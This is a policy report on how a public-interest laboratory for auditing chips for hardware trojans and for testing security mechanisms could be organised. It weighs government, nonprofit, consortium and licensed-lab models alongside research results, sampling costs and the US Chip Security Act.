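# Organisational models for a public-interest chip audit laboratory

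## What a chip audit laboratory would do and why one is proposed

A chip audit laboratory, or hardware audit body, is an organisation that tests chips and reports on their integrity to people other than the maker. It would look for hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes made to a chip during design or manufacture. It would also check whether a chip's security features work as the maker claims. These checks matter most for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that enforce limits on a chip's use or provide proof about it, such as which country the chip is in. Much of the current interest comes from AI. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and some researchers hope that evidence from the chips themselves can be used to verify compliance with future AI treaties.

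Trojans are a concern because most companies that design chips own no advanced factory. They send a finished layout, a file with the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could reach this file by intercepting it in transit, breaking into the foundry's storage, or working at the foundry. One person with access to the files may be enough, since a small change can pass through normal production unnoticed. Nobody can patch a transistor after it is made, so a trojan may last as long as the device.

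US law already reflects the concern, but with bans rather than tests. Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 prohibits federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese makers. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* traces the ban to a fear in Congress of "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software". In 2025, Chinese regulators likewise questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Banning chips by maker requires no laboratory, but it does not help buyers if someone alters a trusted maker's chip before it reaches them.

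### The work, step by step

When the maker helps with an audit, engineers start by reading the design files: the code that describes the chip's logic, the circuit blocks that the maker bought from other firms, and the layout that goes to the foundry. They look for circuits that no specification calls for, open debugging ports, and security checks that some rare input can switch off. Specialists call testing with these files white-box testing, and testing a purchased product without them black-box testing.

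Design review matters because the later comparisons depend on it. To decide whether a finished chip contains a change, the laboratory compares the chip with a reference layout, or its firmware with reference code. If a dishonest employee, a corrupted design tool or a bought-in block put a trojan into the reference itself, the chip will match the reference and the comparison will find nothing. Dorschel and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that the design is clean when it leaves the design house. That assumption is reasonable for a study of imaging, but an auditor could not make it.

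Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, needs its own comparison. The goal is to prove that the software running on a device was built from the source code that the inspectors read, a property called binary equivalence. The maker hands over the source together with the exact compiler, settings and libraries. The laboratory builds the firmware itself and compares the result with the copy in the device, usually using a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons, such as a time stamp inside the file, so the maker first has to make its build process give identical output every time. The laboratory also needs a trustworthy way to read the device, since compromised firmware could return the hash of a clean copy. Because the result covers only one version, each update needs a new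 comparison, which makes firmware matching more an ongoing service than a one-off test.

An attack team then has to try to defeat the finished device's security. It can disturb the power supply at the right instant so that the chip skips a check, measure the chip's power draw to work out a secret key, load an old firmware version with a known vulnerability, or feed false signals to a location check. The useful result is usually an estimate of how much time, skill and equipment an attacker would need, and whether the attack could then be repeated cheaply on thousands of chips, rather than a simple pass or fail.

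How difficult an attack should be depends on the attacker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries. He argues that the proper standard is tamper-evident assurance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification work, because absolute tamper-proofing is too demanding. A laboratory would therefore also need to check whether each attack leaves traces that an inspector could find later. One good first target from the paper is the set of counters that already track operations on Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations). Some proposals would use these counters to meter AI training. Ansari considers that approach the weakest against hostile users, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible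 through firmware interfaces.

Electrical and functional tests on finished chips can also reveal some trojans. They cost little, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend them as routine. But an attacker can design a trojan that stays dormant until a very rare trigger arrives, and no realistic set of test inputs is likely to include that trigger. Finding such a trojan requires examining the circuit itself.

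### Looking at the silicon

Technicians grind and etch the chip away, in this case from the back, until its lowest layers are exposed. A scanning electron microscope then takes thousands of pictures, and software stitches them together, overlays them on the layout and searches for differences. The process destroys the chip. Non-destructive methods exist, but Dorschel and colleagues explain that the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator as their source, and that infrared imaging resolves too little detail.

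The best-documented trial of the method comes from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Endres Puschner and colleagues published it in 2023 as *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The team used four of the chips that one member, Thorben Moos, had designed and had manufactured during his doctoral research. They came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing technology (smaller is newer). The team had both the layouts and the chips but could not add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the layouts instead. His colleagues then searched for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 mismatches. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, often a single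 logic gate, from which designers assemble a chip.

Those are good results, and the researchers spoke of "cautious optimism", but all three misses were on the newest chip, the 28 nm one. Dorschel and colleagues separately report the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip. The original method caught three of the six on the 28 nm chip. Puschner's team thought better recording conditions could help, because a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells at that size, and a clean room and a purpose-built microscope would give sharper images.

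Dorschel and colleagues, a group that includes several of the original researchers, re-examined the same images in 2026 to see whether image quality was really the problem. They reduced each cell to the pattern of its vias, the tiny metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring and show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they averaged up to 50 examples to cancel out noise. This method caught all 24 swaps. It raised 91 false alarms on the 28 nm chip, compared with 343 for the older method, but more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright specks as vias.

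A real attacker would choose swaps that are hard to see, which Moos had not done. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that have the same width but do different things, and scored each pair by the share of vias that match. If two cells have 16 distinct vias between them and 12 coincide, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. The average was about 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 40 and 90 nm chips. Nearly all of these pairs have opposite functions. For example, an inverter, which flips a signal, can look exactly like a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

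Such swaps can do real damage. The researchers changed two cells in a 28 nm layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, and three in a 65 nm layout. The circuit that checks permissions then approved every request, so any program could read protected memory. They tested this only on the design and did not manufacture a chip. The backdoor is also crude, because it would be discovered as soon as an ordinary program tried to access something it shouldn't and succeeded. A version that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps, each giving the auditor another chance to detect the tampering.

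One defence is available at the design stage and adds little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The 28 nm design grew by 0.013%, and the effects on timing and power were below 0.05%. An attacker could still use those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything else in the design. An audit laboratory that screened a foundry's cell library once, before manufacture, might therefore achieve more than one that bought a better microscope. This approach needs a willing designer and comes too late for chips already on the market.

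It is hard to know how far these results apply to current AI chips, which are made with processes several generations beyond 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one 28 nm library and three older ones. Their work also leaves out subtler attacks, such as changes to the chemical doping of individual transistors, which ordinary images do not show. The size of current chips is another problem, since an H100 has 80 billion transistors by Ansari's figure. The Bochum team had roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with even one billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms for someone to check.

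### How many chips the laboratory would have to destroy

Because imaging destroys the chip, the laboratory can only examine a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose that a share *p* of a large shipment carries an alteration and that the laboratory picks *n* chips at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one altered chip in the sample, the laboratory must bring that figure down to 0.05, which means

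n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For *p* = 1% this comes to 299 chips, and for *p* = 0.1% to 2,995. A handy approximation is three divided by *p*.

That number is correct only if the test detects every altered chip. If the laboratory detects an altered chip only with probability *d*, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *d*, and the laboratory needs a larger sample.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chips needed if 1% are altered | Chips needed if 0.1% are altered |
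|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 90% | 332 | 3,328 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The 50% row roughly matches the original Bochum method's performance on cell swaps at 28 nm. At $10,000 per chip, a sample of 299 costs about $3 million, one of 2,995 about $30 million, and one of 5,990 about $60 million, excluding equipment and staff. Leading AI accelerators sell for several times that price, so samples of them would cost several times as much.

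The formula also assumes that the shipment is much larger than the sample. If a shipment of 10,000 chips contained ten altered ones, the laboratory would need a sample of about 2,590, and no customer will agree to a sample that takes about a quarter of the chips it bought.

The number of samples needed depends on where the attacker made the change. A change to the layout, or to the masks from which the foundry prints its chips, ends up in every chip made from those masks. Then *p* is 100% and a handful of samples is enough. Chips that failed their factory test can be used, since they came from the same masks as the good ones. Thousands of samples are needed when the attacker altered only a few chips, for example by swapping parts in a warehouse. For that kind of attack, secure shipping and cheap electrical checks on every unit are probably a better use of money than the microscope.

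The table is based on the assumption that misses occur independently on each chip, as when dust obscures part of a sample. This assumption fails if the altered cell looks the same as the original. The laboratory will then miss it in every specimen, so *d* is zero and no sample is large enough to detect it.

### Who has asked for such a body

The most direct call comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) review the ways to attack a chip from design to manufacture, and the known countermeasures, in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, published in April. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, which fits the Bochum results. They propose several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose corruption would do most harm. Given the sampling calculation,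 some such ranking seems unavoidable. They also suggest "neutral third-party verification authorities" and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets, to get past the industry's secrecy. They want the checks to work across jurisdictions, a diplomatic aim as much as a technical one, so that even geopolitical rivals can cooperate on AI.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same initiative, points out that the political feasibility of an agreement between states can depend on whether it is verifiable. If the evidence of compliance comes from a chip, each side needs some reason to trust the chip, and the manufacturer's word will hardly be enough if the manufacturer is in the other side's territory.

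The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes a commercial case in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. It argues that the United States could export chips more freely if the chips could prove how they were being used. A data centre could show that nobody had tampered with a customer's workload, and a developer could show that its model had passed certain safety evaluations. IFP asks for a publicly backed and open research programme to build these features. The programme would not be an audit body, but a sceptical buyer would have little reason to trust the features until somebody independent had tried to break them. Associated Universities, a US nonprofit that manages scientific facilities, has made its own proposal.

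These callers would send the laboratory different kinds of work at different times. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for treaties, such as meters inside the chip that count its calculations, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years before enough chips carry them. A laboratory that opened soon would have few of these mechanisms to test, but it could look for trojans and might soon have location checks to test.

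### The Chip Security Act

The location checks would come from a bill in the US Congress aimed at smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties, according to the official record, the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* connects the bill to a congressional report that concluded the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

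In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill. This version would give the Secretary of Commerce 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and one year to make them final. From then on, advanced AI chips could be exported only with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The definition covers software, firmware and hardware, as well as periodic on-site audits, attestations from a trusted operator, and location checks that time a signal between the chip and a known landmark.

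The same text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the chip. The early mechanisms are therefore likely to be software, firmware and paperwork. A laboratory would test them mostly by matching firmware and attacking devices. Its electron microscope would be of little use for these tests, though it might help with trojans.

A later provision describes much of the work such a laboratory would do. Within two years of enactment, and every year for three years after that, the Secretary of Commerce would have to study how well anti-tampering methods work, whether they create new weaknesses, and what it would cost an adversary to defeat them at scale. Nobody can answer the last question without attacking real devices. The Secretary would consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy, but the provision assigns no laboratory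 to the study. Elsewhere the amendment lists federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) among the bodies whose advice the Secretary must seek. A government agency sponsors each FFRDC, and an outside organisation operates it.

Rehman (2026) criticises the timetable as slow in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims legal experience. The committee's version extended the main deadline from 180 days to one year, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the on-site audits are only "periodic". An operator who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The objection seems sound, and it applies equally to a chip laboratory that tests only samples the maker has prepared for it.

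By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and new disclosures about export licences had built support for tighter controls. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed on 3 December to put the Act and two related bills into the final defence package. This was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, and the sources said they had changed little. The package was not yet public and Congress still had to pass it, as it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.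 Nvidia had also announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its own location-tracking software.

### What an organisational form consists of

The Oxford phrase "neutral third-party" and the Act both leave open what kind of organisation should do the work. So does "public-interest", which people use loosely. A workable meaning is that the laboratory owes its findings to those who depend on the chip but neither made it nor ordered the test: buyers, regulators, other governments, and people whose data pass through it. Tax status does not determine whether a laboratory meets this definition, since a commercial laboratory with a duty to publish could meet it, while a charity that kept every report secret for its client would not.

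Labels such as "government laboratory" or "nonprofit" also run together four decisions that a founder can make separately.

Ownership of the laboratory determines who appoints its director and who can close it. It also affects whether a foreign government will believe the results and how easily staff can obtain a security clearance, which is government permission for a person or site to handle classified information.

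Funding can come from taxpayers, donors, chip buyers, an industry levy or the company whose chips are being tested. In a supplier-pays arrangement, that company hires and pays the laboratory, which keeps public costs down but gives the laboratory an obvious reason to please its customer.

The evaluation laboratory carries out the tests. It may be the audit body itself or a contractor. Where several laboratories compete for the work, someone usually has to grant them accreditation, the formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to do certain tests.

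The certification body reviews the test results and signs the certificate. If a different organisation did the tests, this review gives the reader a second check on the results; otherwise, the reader has to trust one institution for both the testing and the review.

The four forms under discussion are customary bundles of these decisions, and in practice each can vary.

| Form | Who owns it | Who pays | Who tests | Who signs |
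|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state | Taxpayers | Public employees or a contractor | A public agency |
| Independent nonprofit | No shareholders; a board governs | Grants, contracts, fees | Its own staff | The nonprofit |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | Members' dues | A shared laboratory | The consortium |
| Licensed private laboratories | Private firms | Usually the company under test | Accredited laboratories | A public certification body |

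The kinds of test affect these choices differently. Design review and firmware matching need the maker's files, so the maker has to be willing to give the tester access. An attack team can work on devices bought on the open market, so it needs skill and money more than permission. Imaging needs the maker's layout for comparison and a budget for ruined chips. Someone other than the maker also has to choose the samples, because a maker with something to hide could send clean ones.

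## The case for a government laboratory

The state has powers that no other owner could give the laboratory. A government can make a chipmaker's design files a condition of a contract or an export licence, whereas a nonprofit has to ask for them and can be refused. When the US military ordered a new chip for its satellite-navigation receivers, it required the vendors to hand over all their design information and to share it with government laboratories. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes this case. A congressional committee ordered the review from Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, and it sets out the conclusions of 27 experts she assembled from government, industry and universities.

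A government laboratory can also draw on secret intelligence. An intelligence agency may have seen some of the unpublished methods that foreign attackers use, which would help testers know where to look. Coleman's panel heard classified briefings, open only to people with security clearances, from Sandia National Laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects government systems.

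Some tests have no commercial buyer. A company that sells millions of chips has little reason to destroy 3,000 of them to look for an attack that only a hostile state would attempt. The military already spends money for similar reasons. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, defends its programme of approved chip factories partly on the grounds that it guarantees access for the government's typically small orders. For 2022 the president asked Congress for $509.2 million for trusted and assured microelectronics, including $243.2 million for secure design and new assurance methods. The $30 million sample of 2,995 chips would have cost about an eighth of the second sum. The military's willingness to pay has limits, though. Coleman's panel knew of no programme that had manufactured chips on the principle of reducing risk regardless of cost.

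A public laboratory loses no business when it fails a product, and its engineers draw the same salary either way. It also has to answer to outsiders, whereas a private laboratory rarely has to open its files to them. Much of what the public knows about the faults of the existing military system comes from Coleman's review and from the Pentagon's inspector general.

### How the Joint Federated Assurance Center works

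The nearest thing to such a laboratory in the United States is the Joint Federated Assurance Center, which helps military programmes keep their hardware and software free of planted or accidental vulnerabilities. Congress first called for it in the defence act for 2014 and wrote it into permanent law in December 2024, in what is now section 4129 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Joint Federated Assurance Center*). That section places it in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, as a federation of existing organisations. Its duties include standardising test methods, modelling threats across the whole supply chain, pooling purchases of tools and building a library of certified, reusable circuit blocks.

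Every member organisation has at least one seat on the steering group, which the under secretaries for research and for acquisition co-chair. The group must continually evaluate the Center's capabilities, so the members are in effect evaluating their own work. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide to programmable chips, lists four hardware laboratories: NSA's own, one at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Navy's centre at Crane in Indiana, and an Army laboratory.

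Requests come from programme offices, the teams that buy a particular aircraft, radio or missile. According to the DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022), an office files a ticket and a coordination centre finds a laboratory with the right skills. Each laboratory has its own chain of command and its own way of taking payment from the office. The Center's paying customers therefore buy chips instead of making them, so they have good reason to want to hear about a trojan. But a programme office also wants its equipment on time. Coleman's panel warned that a security concern could significantly affect cost and schedule if it surfaced late, which gives an office a reason to ask fewer questions.

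### One chip, from order to decision

The Center asks for more protection for some chips than for others. NSA drafted three levels of hardware assurance, and its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines them by the harm that would follow if a system failed or an enemy subverted it. At Level 1, the government would lose a meaningful capability, but the military's essential operations would continue. At Level 2, the harm would be grave, but backups could take over and the failure would not spread across many systems. At Level 3, the failure would interrupt essential operations, could spread immediately, and might threaten the existence of the government.

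The levels also determine how strong an attacker the designers must plan for. NSA rates each attack by how hard it is to carry out and how useful it is to the attacker. Difficulty depends on the access, technology and investment required. An easy attack needs one available way in and public technology, while the hardest needs several difficult ways in and the directed effort of a whole nation. Usefulness depends on how much damage the attack does and how well the attacker can aim it.

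Suppose the military orders a custom chip to record maintenance data on a new aircraft. The official who approves the programme's milestones puts the aircraft at Level 3, as in NSA's own illustration, and every critical component starts there too. The programme then asks what would happen to the mission if the recorder failed, and reads off the chip's level:

| Level of the whole system | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable loss | Serious, unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
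|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | None set | None set | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The aircraft can complete its mission without a maintenance recorder, so the recorder's chip drops to Level 1. But NSA does not allow a networked component to have a lower level than any component with which it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. If the recorder shares an unfiltered data line with the flight computer, its chip goes back up to Level 3. NSA gives the example of a part that manages power, which may be simple and hold no secrets but could do catastrophic damage if an attacker controlled it. This example assumes that the engineers have isolated the recorder properly, so its chip stays at Level 1.

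Custom chips at Level 1 have had their own guide since 25 August 2026. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reported that it came out with a catalogue that sorts threats into 18 categories. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, has published a more detailed account. The programme must use Pentagon-accredited suppliers or request a waiver, and it should add its own checks for any work done elsewhere. If the recorder's designers are accredited but its factory is not, the programme requests a waiver for the factory and chooses extra protections from the guide. It might also review the bought-in circuit blocks, limit who can change the design files, and agree in advance which files the government will accept. The programme records these choices in its protection plan.

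The Center's laboratories can then examine the evidence. A pilot called RAMP tested this on three military designs from BAE and Raytheon, using a draft of the Level 1 rules. Both design teams and both factories delivered the data the government requested, and they already collected nearly all of it for their own purposes. The reviewers found inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities and gaps. They also struggled with the volume of data, and licences sometimes restricted access to named individuals.

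Coleman's panel wanted programme offices to stop treating such a review as pass or fail and to use the data to analyse the remaining risk. The recorder would therefore receive no certificate, but its programme office would learn what might still be wrong with it and decide whether to accept that risk.

More than 80% of the satellite-navigation chip's protections overlapped with the draft Level 1 rules, and the contract required complete design files. But confidentiality agreements and disputes over data rights kept important blocks out of the files, which limited the laboratories' ability to rebuild and verify the design. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a modern chip contains work by many others. The state's legal powers are therefore weaker in practice than the case for a government laboratory suggests, at least when they come from purchasing alone. A statute could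 bind the other suppliers, but the Center's statute gives it no power to demand their files.

### Approved factories or evidence from production

The Pentagon's older way of guarding against tampering is to approve the factories that make its chips. Since 2004 its Defense Microelectronics Activity has accredited suppliers under the "trusted foundry" programme, with controls on the people, buildings and information involved. Pentagon rules require custom chips for critical systems to come from these suppliers. NDIA, the defence industry association, argued in 2022 slides that accredited suppliers reduce the risk of tampering and counterfeits, and keep old parts available long after commercial makers drop them. The agency's director, Nicholas Martin, called accreditation "a benchmark in semiconductor assurance" in remarks that Silicon Semiconductor printed.

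The programme's weakness is that the most advanced factories do not take part. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), written by a joint industry and government group, explains that the top category of accreditation essentially requires a facility clearance for secret work, which excludes most foreign factories. At the time, the most advanced accredited process was 32 nm, while commercial factories offered 14 and 16 nm. The inspector general's report adds that an advanced factory needs engineers so specialised that it has to recruit worldwide, which conflicts with rules restricting foreign nationals' access.

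In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would move to "quantifiable assurance". This means collecting the records that commercial factories already keep and searching them for signs of interference. For example, if a batch of wafers sat unexpectedly for two days, somebody may have had time to alter it. Production counts can also show whether a factory made extra copies of a design.

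The inspector general found that this change was behind schedule. Congress had set a deadline of January 2021 for new security standards, and the Pentagon missed it. NSA had declined to lead the work jointly with the Navy's Crane centre because it could not expand its capacity in time. The Center's laboratories lacked the capacity for all the requests, and under its rules the Pentagon's head of microelectronics had no authority to decide which came first. The inspector general recommended a new charter and a way of setting priorities, but took no position on which method was better.

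The Pentagon replied that it could not plan a full transition until the new method had proved at least as protective as the old one. The committee that ordered Coleman's review thought this condition impossible to meet, since nobody can prove that any security model works. The committee's objection is strong, because nobody had proved the old model either. According to Coleman, the trusted foundry programme protects secrets well but relies on ordinary commercial practice to keep the chip itself intact, without checking that it does.

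Her panel called the choice between accreditation and production data a "false dichotomy". The military needs accreditation to keep classified designs away from people who should not see them, and it needs production data because that data can reveal changes to a chip. The panel also rejected the word "quantifiable", because evidence can support a judgement about assurance but cannot measure it.

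The panel rated mask and wafer production as the least vulnerable stage, and design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration as the most exposed. It advised against making factory security the priority for new funding. If the panel is right, a laboratory that spent most of its budget on electron microscopes would be checking the least vulnerable stage. There are two reasons to treat this finding with caution. First, the panel included employees of Microsoft, which led the RAMP pilot, and of Intel, whose process made two of the three pilot chips. They had knowledge that few outsiders have, but their employers benefit if the military trusts commercial production. Second, the panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip in the factory without detection, which is harder to accept given the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues later described.

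The Pentagon has since kept both methods. *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, a June 2025 DoD instruction, tells the department's branches to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. It also allows "evidence-based assurance" and other risk-based methods that the head of a branch approves. The old programme remains well funded. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes a deal for secure manufacturing at the company's US factories. But accredited suppliers are of little use for current AI chips, because in 2023 the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm, and these chips use much newer processes.

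### What a civilian version would have to change

The Center's main limit is that it exists to serve one department. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* notes that even the Center's contact website requires a military identity card, so a hospital, a foreign ministry or a cloud company cannot use it to request help.

Its technical coverage is also narrow. Coleman's panel found that the great majority of chips in military systems are ordinary commercial products, yet the quantifiable assurance work left them out. In 2022 NSA planned guides for commercial products at all three levels, but its public list, which runs to August 2026, contains none. The guides for Levels 2 and 3 cover only programmable chips. According to Rambus, the new guide for custom chips mainly addresses packages with a single piece of silicon and leaves out firmware. These gaps affect AI accelerators, which are usually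 commercial products that combine several pieces of silicon in one package and depend heavily on firmware.

Supporters of a government laboratory can reply that these limits come from the Center's mission, and that Congress could write a different one. This is a fair point about the methods, because an attack takes the same resources whichever department bought the chip. A civilian laboratory could therefore adopt NSA's threat ratings almost unchanged, but it would have to rewrite the part about consequences. Its Level 3, for example, might cover chips whose subversion would let a state break an AI treaty undetected.

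The mandate would need more work. Coleman's panel saw that the intelligence agencies and the departments of Energy and Commerce also need chip assurance, and that nobody coordinated it. The panel proposed an office within one of the armed services and a standards board led by the NSA, but these would still not cover ordinary buyers. A civilian laboratory would also need something to replace the leverage that military contracts provide. Export licences under the Chip Security Act could do this for advanced AI chips, but only for those that leave the country.

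Publication would be a bigger break with current practice. NSA publishes guidance, but the statute does not require publication of what the Center finds in a particular chip. A public-interest laboratory would need a duty to publish its findings, after a delay that lets the maker fix the fault. It could release the exact version tested, the methods and the estimated cost of an attack, but withhold instructions that would help an attacker. This duty is hard to reconcile with the argument from secret intelligence. If the laboratory rejects a chip because of a spy's report, it cannot show outsiders why, so they have to trust its judgment.

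The existing laboratories already struggle to keep up with demand, and taking on more customers would lengthen the queue. The research office's microelectronics assurance work employed the equivalent of 215 full-time staff, including 134 support contractors, according to Coleman. A civilian service would therefore need its own budget and staff, and a published rule for deciding which chips come first.

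The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, is a plausible host. It could carry out the anti-tampering studies that the Chip Security Act would require from the department. Congress has already required the Pentagon to consult NIST's director on its chip security standards. NIST has also held a workshop on semiconductor security, where experts discussed measures and reference data for testing. The workshop is useful preparation for writing test methods, but much less so for running an attack team or taking apart thousands of chips.

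The location has drawbacks too. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and subsidises chipmakers, so a bad audit result could embarrass the laboratory's parent department. A later administration could cancel the programme. Some foreign buyers will also remember Dual_EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and that many cryptographers believe NSA deliberately weakened.

The most practical arrangement is probably for NIST to choose the samples, set the methods and publish the results, while paying the Center's laboratories for imaging until it can do its own. NSA could suggest what to look for but should have no right to change or withhold a report, because outsiders would otherwise have good reason to treat the civilian laboratory as an extension of the military one.

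## The case for an independent nonprofit

A laboratory outside the government would not have to convince anyone that it is independent of the NSA or the department that licenses chip exports. An independent nonprofit also has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its work, so no owner profits when it passes a chip. Its director does not report to a minister or a chipmaker.

The greatest benefit is probably the freedom to choose what to test. A government laboratory tests what its sponsor needs, and a commercial one tests what its customers send in. A nonprofit with its own money could attack the location check on an AI accelerator and publish what the attack cost, even if the result embarrassed both the company that built the check and the officials who approved it. It could also examine chips that no agency worries about, such as those in cheap routers. It would buy its samples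 from dealers instead of accepting them from the makers.

Research institutes already show why this freedom matters. The researchers who ran the Bochum trials published what their methods missed, including the look-alike cells. A company that sold chip imaging would have had little reason to disclose those weaknesses. But universities reward new findings, and repeating a known check on every firmware update does not earn a doctorate, so a permanent audit service needs different staff and a different budget.

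A nonprofit will also find it hard to keep its freedom to publish if it needs access to the maker's files. It has to negotiate for them, and a maker that hands over its most valuable secrets will want some control over the report. A laboratory that works only on purchased devices avoids this problem, but it can't review designs or do most firmware matching.

### The Associated Universities proposal

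The most developed American plan comes from the nonprofit Associated Universities. Its *Establish a Government-Wide Trusted Microelectronics Research, Test and Evaluation Laboratory* proposes a new body with 100 to 150 staff that would test chips, write security standards and do research. Associated Universities gives the fullest version of the plan in *Securing Production of America’s Information and Computer Technology* (2025).

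The plan starts from the government's weak position as a customer. National security buyers account for less than 1% of the chip market, so makers put price and speed ahead of security. According to Associated Universities' *Restoring U.S. Primacy in Microelectronics* (2025), the government's own efforts are also scattered, with each agency promoting whatever suits its own narrow mission. Coleman's panel made a similar complaint. The proposed remedy is one organisation that follows a chip from design through manufacture and distribution to use.

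In its first year or two, the laboratory would consult makers of secure chips, draw up a research plan and agree on measurable criteria for hardware integrity. It would also run a pilot testing programme, mostly with equipment that universities such as Florida and Georgia Tech already own. Later it would build its own facilities and borrow rare instruments from partners. A network of outside experts would review its work and join its red teams, which play the part of an attacker.

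Chips that met the standards would receive a certificate. Associated Universities also want a less demanding certificate of provenance, which would record where a company made a component and how it travelled. That could help against chips being swapped in a warehouse, but not against a trojan in the original design, because a corrupted chip can still have accurate shipping records.

The papers leave the legal form open. The laboratory could be a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), or a consortium of government, industry and academic experts under "other transaction authority", which lets an agency sign agreements outside the usual purchasing rules. Associated Universities prefer a new FFRDC. They reject the cheaper idea of paying existing centres to test chips as a sideline, because they expect demand to grow too large. They may be right, but they have an interest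 in the decision because they offer to set up the new centre themselves.

Defence funding of about $30 million a year would pay for the laboratory at first, and fees should replace it within five years. Part of a supplier's fee would depend on how many certified chips it sold to the government. The laboratory would then earn more when the government bought more of the chips it had approved, which would give it a financial interest much like a shareholder's.

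### How independent an FFRDC is

An agency creates an FFRDC when it has a lasting technical need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet. It signs a long-term agreement with a university, nonprofit or company to operate the centre. For example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the Department of Energy. The staff work for the operator, so the centre can hire and buy more flexibly than a government office.

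Federal purchasing rules have long given these centres access to government and supplier data that a normal contractor would not see. In return, a centre must avoid conflicts of interest, keep its sponsor fully informed of its affairs and not use its position to compete with private firms. These terms suit a chip audit because a maker that would never show its layout to a rival's contractor might show it to an organisation that cannot sell chips.

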